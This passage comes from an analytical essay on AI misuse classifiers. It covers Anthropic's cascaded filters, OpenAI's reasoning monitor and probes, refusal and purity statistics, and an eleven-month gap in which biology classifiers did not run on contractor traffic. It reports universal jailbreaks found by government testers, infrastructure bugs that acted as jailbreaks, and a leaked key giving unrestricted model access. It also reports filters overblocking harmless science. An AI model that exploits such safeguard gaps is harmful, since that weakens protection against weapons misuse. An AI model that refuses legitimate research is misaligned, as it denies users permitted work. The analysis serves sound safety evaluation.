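| Probe, then combined score | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in about 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the counts, assuming that discoveries are independent random events. A tester who finds one attack may find several related ones, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

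All four ranges overlap. If the oldest and newest filters were equally strong, the newest would have had at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two about 15% of the time. Pooling the three filters that read whole exchanges gives better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce so few about 4% of the time. Reading the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the counts are too small to rank the three later filters. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 0.00878 per thousand queries from 0.00505 would take about 8 million queries on each filter.

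The testing conditions changed too. The four filters guarded three different Claude models. Before testing the third filter, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards for methods that worked on many questions, and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. These changes could have made the later testers more effective. But testers also no longer had to spend credits on queries, which could have led them to send more queries per discovery and made the later filters look stronger. The totals include only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, so the filter's behaviour affects how many queries are counted.

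Discovery times are no more conclusive. The one vulnerability in the newest filter took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum time of the four. But with only one discovery, the minimum is also the average, and filters with fewer discoveries tend to have higher minimums.

A bounty programme can also miss methods that more determined attackers would find. No bounty hunter found a method that got all eight questions answered against the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

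The newest filter uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas the first filter of this kind, published in 2025, added 23.7%.

### What the first stage did to refusals

The second and third filters come close to a natural experiment on compounding. Both end in an exchange classifier, but the third has an extra stage in front that clears about 90% of traffic. Refusals fell from 0.038% with the second filter to 0.036% with the third. If the two stages' false alarms were independent, the extra stage would have removed about 90% of the exchange classifier's false alarms, and refusals would have fallen to about 0.004%.

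The first stage therefore seems to have escalated about 95% of what the second stage would have refused anyway. The correlation between the two stages' flags would be only 0.055, but that is close to the maximum of 0.058 for stages that flag 10% and 0.038% of traffic. Even if the first stage escalated every real case, it would have raised purity by only about 6%, for example from 2% to 2.1%.

This comparison has three weaknesses, but none is large enough to make it plausible that the stages are independent. One is that Cunningham and colleagues changed the second stage at the same time, from a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 to one based on Haiku 4.5. If the stages were independent, the new classifier would have to refuse 0.36% of traffic by itself, more than nine times as much as the old one. That is unlikely, because the team set both classifiers to flag 0.1% of the same public chat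 collection.

Some of the refused exchanges were also real misuse, which both stages should flag. But real misuse could explain the result only if about 94% of refusals were correct and about one exchange in 2,800 was a real attempt to get help with such weapons. Traffic also varies from week to week, and the refusal rates come from each filter's first week in use. This variation could hide a modest improvement but probably not a tenfold one.

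The overlap is expected from the design. Cunningham and colleagues trained both stages with the same pipeline and set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-teaming examples. The first stage exists to save money, so it should escalate everything the second stage would refuse. The cascade accounts for only a factor of about 1.8 in the headline 5.4-fold cost reduction, because the updated second stage accounts for a factor of three.

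The newest filter escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The second stage produced a large gain, but the first stage contributed little to it. An exchange classifier with no stage in front of it refused even less traffic.

### A ceiling on purity

A filter can't catch more misuse than there is. Its purity therefore has an upper limit that doesn't depend on its recall or on how its stages work:

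purity ≤ base rate ÷ share of traffic flagged

The table applies this limit to the newest filter's escalations and refusals.

| Misuse in traffic | Highest possible purity of escalations (5.5% of traffic) | Highest possible purity of refusals (0.05% of traffic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 20% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.018% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

If misuse makes up 1 in 100,000 exchanges, at least 49 out of 50 refusals are false alarms, even if the filter catches all misuse. To reach 50% purity, the level suggested earlier for human review, the filter would have to flag at most 0.002% of traffic, which is 1/25 of what it flags now.

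The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the base rate of misuse. If the filter has 95% recall and refuses 0.05% of exchanges, at most one exchange in 1,900 is misuse of the kind it looks for. The true rate is probably much lower, since this limit assumes that every refusal was correct.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, but Anthropic's summary of the work calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates would be nearly equal if almost all refused queries were harmless.

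Anthropic reports a fall in the refusal rate from 0.38% with the first published filter to 0.05% with the newest. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design refused only 0.073%, and against that baseline the drop is about a third. The newest filter had a higher refusal rate than the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade. Its figure comes from a month of "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter scored live traffic without acting on it, so even these comparisons are approximate.

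### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The first stage of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 filter uses fast classifiers only to detect whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a "safety reasoner", makes the remaining judgments.

A topic filter clears unrelated requests, such as cake recipes, without further review, but it sends nearly all harmless biology questions to the reasoner along with the misuse. This is a sensible way to save compute. However, the filter's likelihood ratio between misuse and harmless biology is close to 1, so the reasoner has to provide almost all of the separation between them, and the two tiers' enrichment doesn't compound.

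OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two models released in July 2026, to monitor each model as it writes. When a classifier fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

OpenAI tested the whole monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline production traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples.

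| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall for prompts or answers alone, which suggests that a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either one. If so, the table shows that the two checks often miss the same cases. In biology, independent checks would have missed 1.3% of cases, but the monitor missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, independent checks would have missed 5.1%, but the monitor missed 19.4%, only slightly less than the answer check missed alone. By Yang's measure, the two checks amount to about 1.35 independent layers in biology and 1.1 in cybersecurity. The overlap is not surprising, because the same monitor reads both the prompt and the answer.

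OpenAI published these recall figures without a matching false alarm rate, so a likelihood ratio can't be calculated from them. OpenAI also reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, which gives a clue about purity. If the older safeguards caught at least half of the real misuse, the new ones can catch at most twice as much, so purity on the same traffic would have fallen by at least 80%. OpenAI acknowledges the friction for harmless users and lets them retry on a less capable model.

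The model's own refusals are another layer, which OpenAI trains separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". On severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an unsafe answer 5.7% of the time. The monitor's miss rate is 5.2%, so if the two layers failed independently, about 0.3% of such requests would get past both. OpenAI reports results for the two layers on different test sets, so the real overlap is unknown.

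GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, builds on the same safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model's unsafe answers to severe biology requests fell to 0.2%, while its unnecessary refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. If every safe answer to a severe request counts as a flag, the likelihood ratio fell from about 86 to about 45. The model's refusals therefore became weaker evidence of misuse, even though the model became much harder to misuse.

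The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing the GPT-5.6 filter, often within hours. These are methods that work across many forbidden requests. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and see its verdicts immediately. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A recall of 80.6% on fixed cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would stop a skilled attacker who can keep trying.

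Google also runs activation probes in public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. Their published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how much live traffic the probes flag.

### Claude Fable 5 and harmless science

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a biology request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, takes over. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

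Users quickly noticed the overblocking. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that it became a running joke and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after Anthropic loosened the filter in August, one user joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Rerouting so much traffic guarantees low purity. If a filter interrupts 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 involves misuse, at most 0.2% of the interrupted sessions can be misuse. Anthropic accepted this low purity because it judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

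To loosen the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training data, describing harmless uses in much more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments before retraining the classifier. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, but it gave no recall figure.

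The size of the improvement depends on which of Anthropic's descriptions is right. If the 85% cut it reported in August covered all biology switches and let no extra misuse through, at most 15% of the earlier switches were misuse. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version of the model, instead describes the 85% as a cut in switches for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The figure would then leave out professional research, and the 15% limit wouldn't follow.

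"False alarm" is ambiguous when the flagged request comes from professional research. Fable 5 still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a weaker model, and Anthropic counts this as the filter working correctly. A vaccine researcher's request that is sent to Opus 5 is therefore a true positive under the policy, but a false alarm if the goal is to find misuse. A company could report very high purity under its policy even if almost none of the people it interrupted meant harm.

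Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, partly because it now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing this would have reduced interruptions even if the classifier had become no better at telling users apart. Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. Both descriptions can be right if nearly all the interruptions were false positives, as we would expect with a low base rate of misuse.

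Complaints are useful evidence of false alarms only when users know that a filter has acted. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of another set of Fable 5 safeguards, aimed at people using the model to develop competitors. These safeguards reduce the model's effectiveness without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A harmless user affected by them would probably blame the model rather than a filter.

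### Eleven months without a biology filter

The journalist Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. No measurement of recall would have revealed this failure. About 50,000 people had access, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Together they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

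The cause was a marker meant for internal traffic. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so a later stage couldn't have caught what the first missed. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one setting disabled several layers at once.

A filter's overall recall is its recall on the traffic it screens multiplied by the share of misuse it screens. A classifier with 95% recall that screens nine tenths of misuse catches 85.5% of it. If an attacker knows about an unscreened route, the filter catches none of that attacker's requests. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found in their own red-teaming that infrastructure bugs could serve as jailbreaks.

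Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biology. The results are the closest these records come to a purity confirmed by reviewers.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Anthropic's staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The confirmed purity was therefore zero, but with a sample this small, the long-run purity of transcripts selected this way could be as high as about 5%.

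About 95% of the flags disappeared as soon as Anthropic knew who had written the messages and why. A good red-teamer writes what an attacker would write, so a better text classifier could not have separated the two.

Someone may still have misused the gap, because Sonnet 5's recall in this review is unknown and it read only the human side of the conversations, which gave it less information than an exchange classifier gets. It also flagged very little. At the newest filter's 0.05% refusal rate, the same number of exchanges would have produced about 66,500 refusals, although contractors' traffic differs from the public's and the review looked only for high-risk biology.

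Anthropic was mainly concerned that similar gaps might exist. The blogger thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and thinks someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have bypassed them. He also notes a separate incident in which a few contractors obtained a key giving them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

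### Base rates and reviewed flags

None of these companies appears to have published a base rate for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol come closest. Besides the harassment figure given earlier, OpenAI forecast forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of conversation turns and forbidden mental-health responses in 0.02%. All three are rates of bad answers, not of attempts.

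Case reports confirm that serious attempts at misuse happen. The Florida radio station WDBO reports that Anthropic found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents only selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so we can't use it to estimate whether misuse occurs in 1 in 100,000 exchanges or 1 in 10 million. The newest filter's purity would be at most 2% at the higher rate and 0.02% at the lower.

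The companies also don't seem to have published the purity of an ordinary production filter, as confirmed by human reviewers. Measuring it would not take many reviewers. If the true purity were 2%, a random sample of 500 refusals would contain about ten real cases, enough to place purity between roughly 1% and 4%. The reviewers would need some information about who made each request.

Anthropic may soon see fewer of these cases. Its planned system for business customers keeps their data in cloud storage they control, and by default the customer does any human review. An employer knows much more than Anthropic about its staff's work, so it should be better at recognising false alarms. But the verdicts will be scattered across many companies unless they agree to share them.

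### Checking the account instead of the exchange

Both companies now use evidence about the user to handle requests they can't judge from the text alone. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies people's identities before giving them more freedom to do defensive security work, and a separate programme vets biology organisations. Anthropic has similar programmes for security professionals and life scientists. These programmes are real examples of the earlier calculation's check on who is asking.

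OpenAI describes a series of steps it can take when an account raises suspicion: add monitoring, block a wider range of requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove the most sensitive capabilities, or suspend the account. With GPT-6 Astra, it also gives its monitors more context when they examine high-risk users. A mild first step makes a false alarm less harmful and gives the company time to collect more evidence before it takes a harsher one.

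This depends on knowing which exchanges come from the same person. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's requests through one account. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and without it, a hundred flags on one account could come from one determined attacker or from a hundred students.

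OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and expects it to catch some legitimate defenders. It doesn't say how many accounts reach manual review or how many of those turn out to be malicious, and Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals don't include either number.
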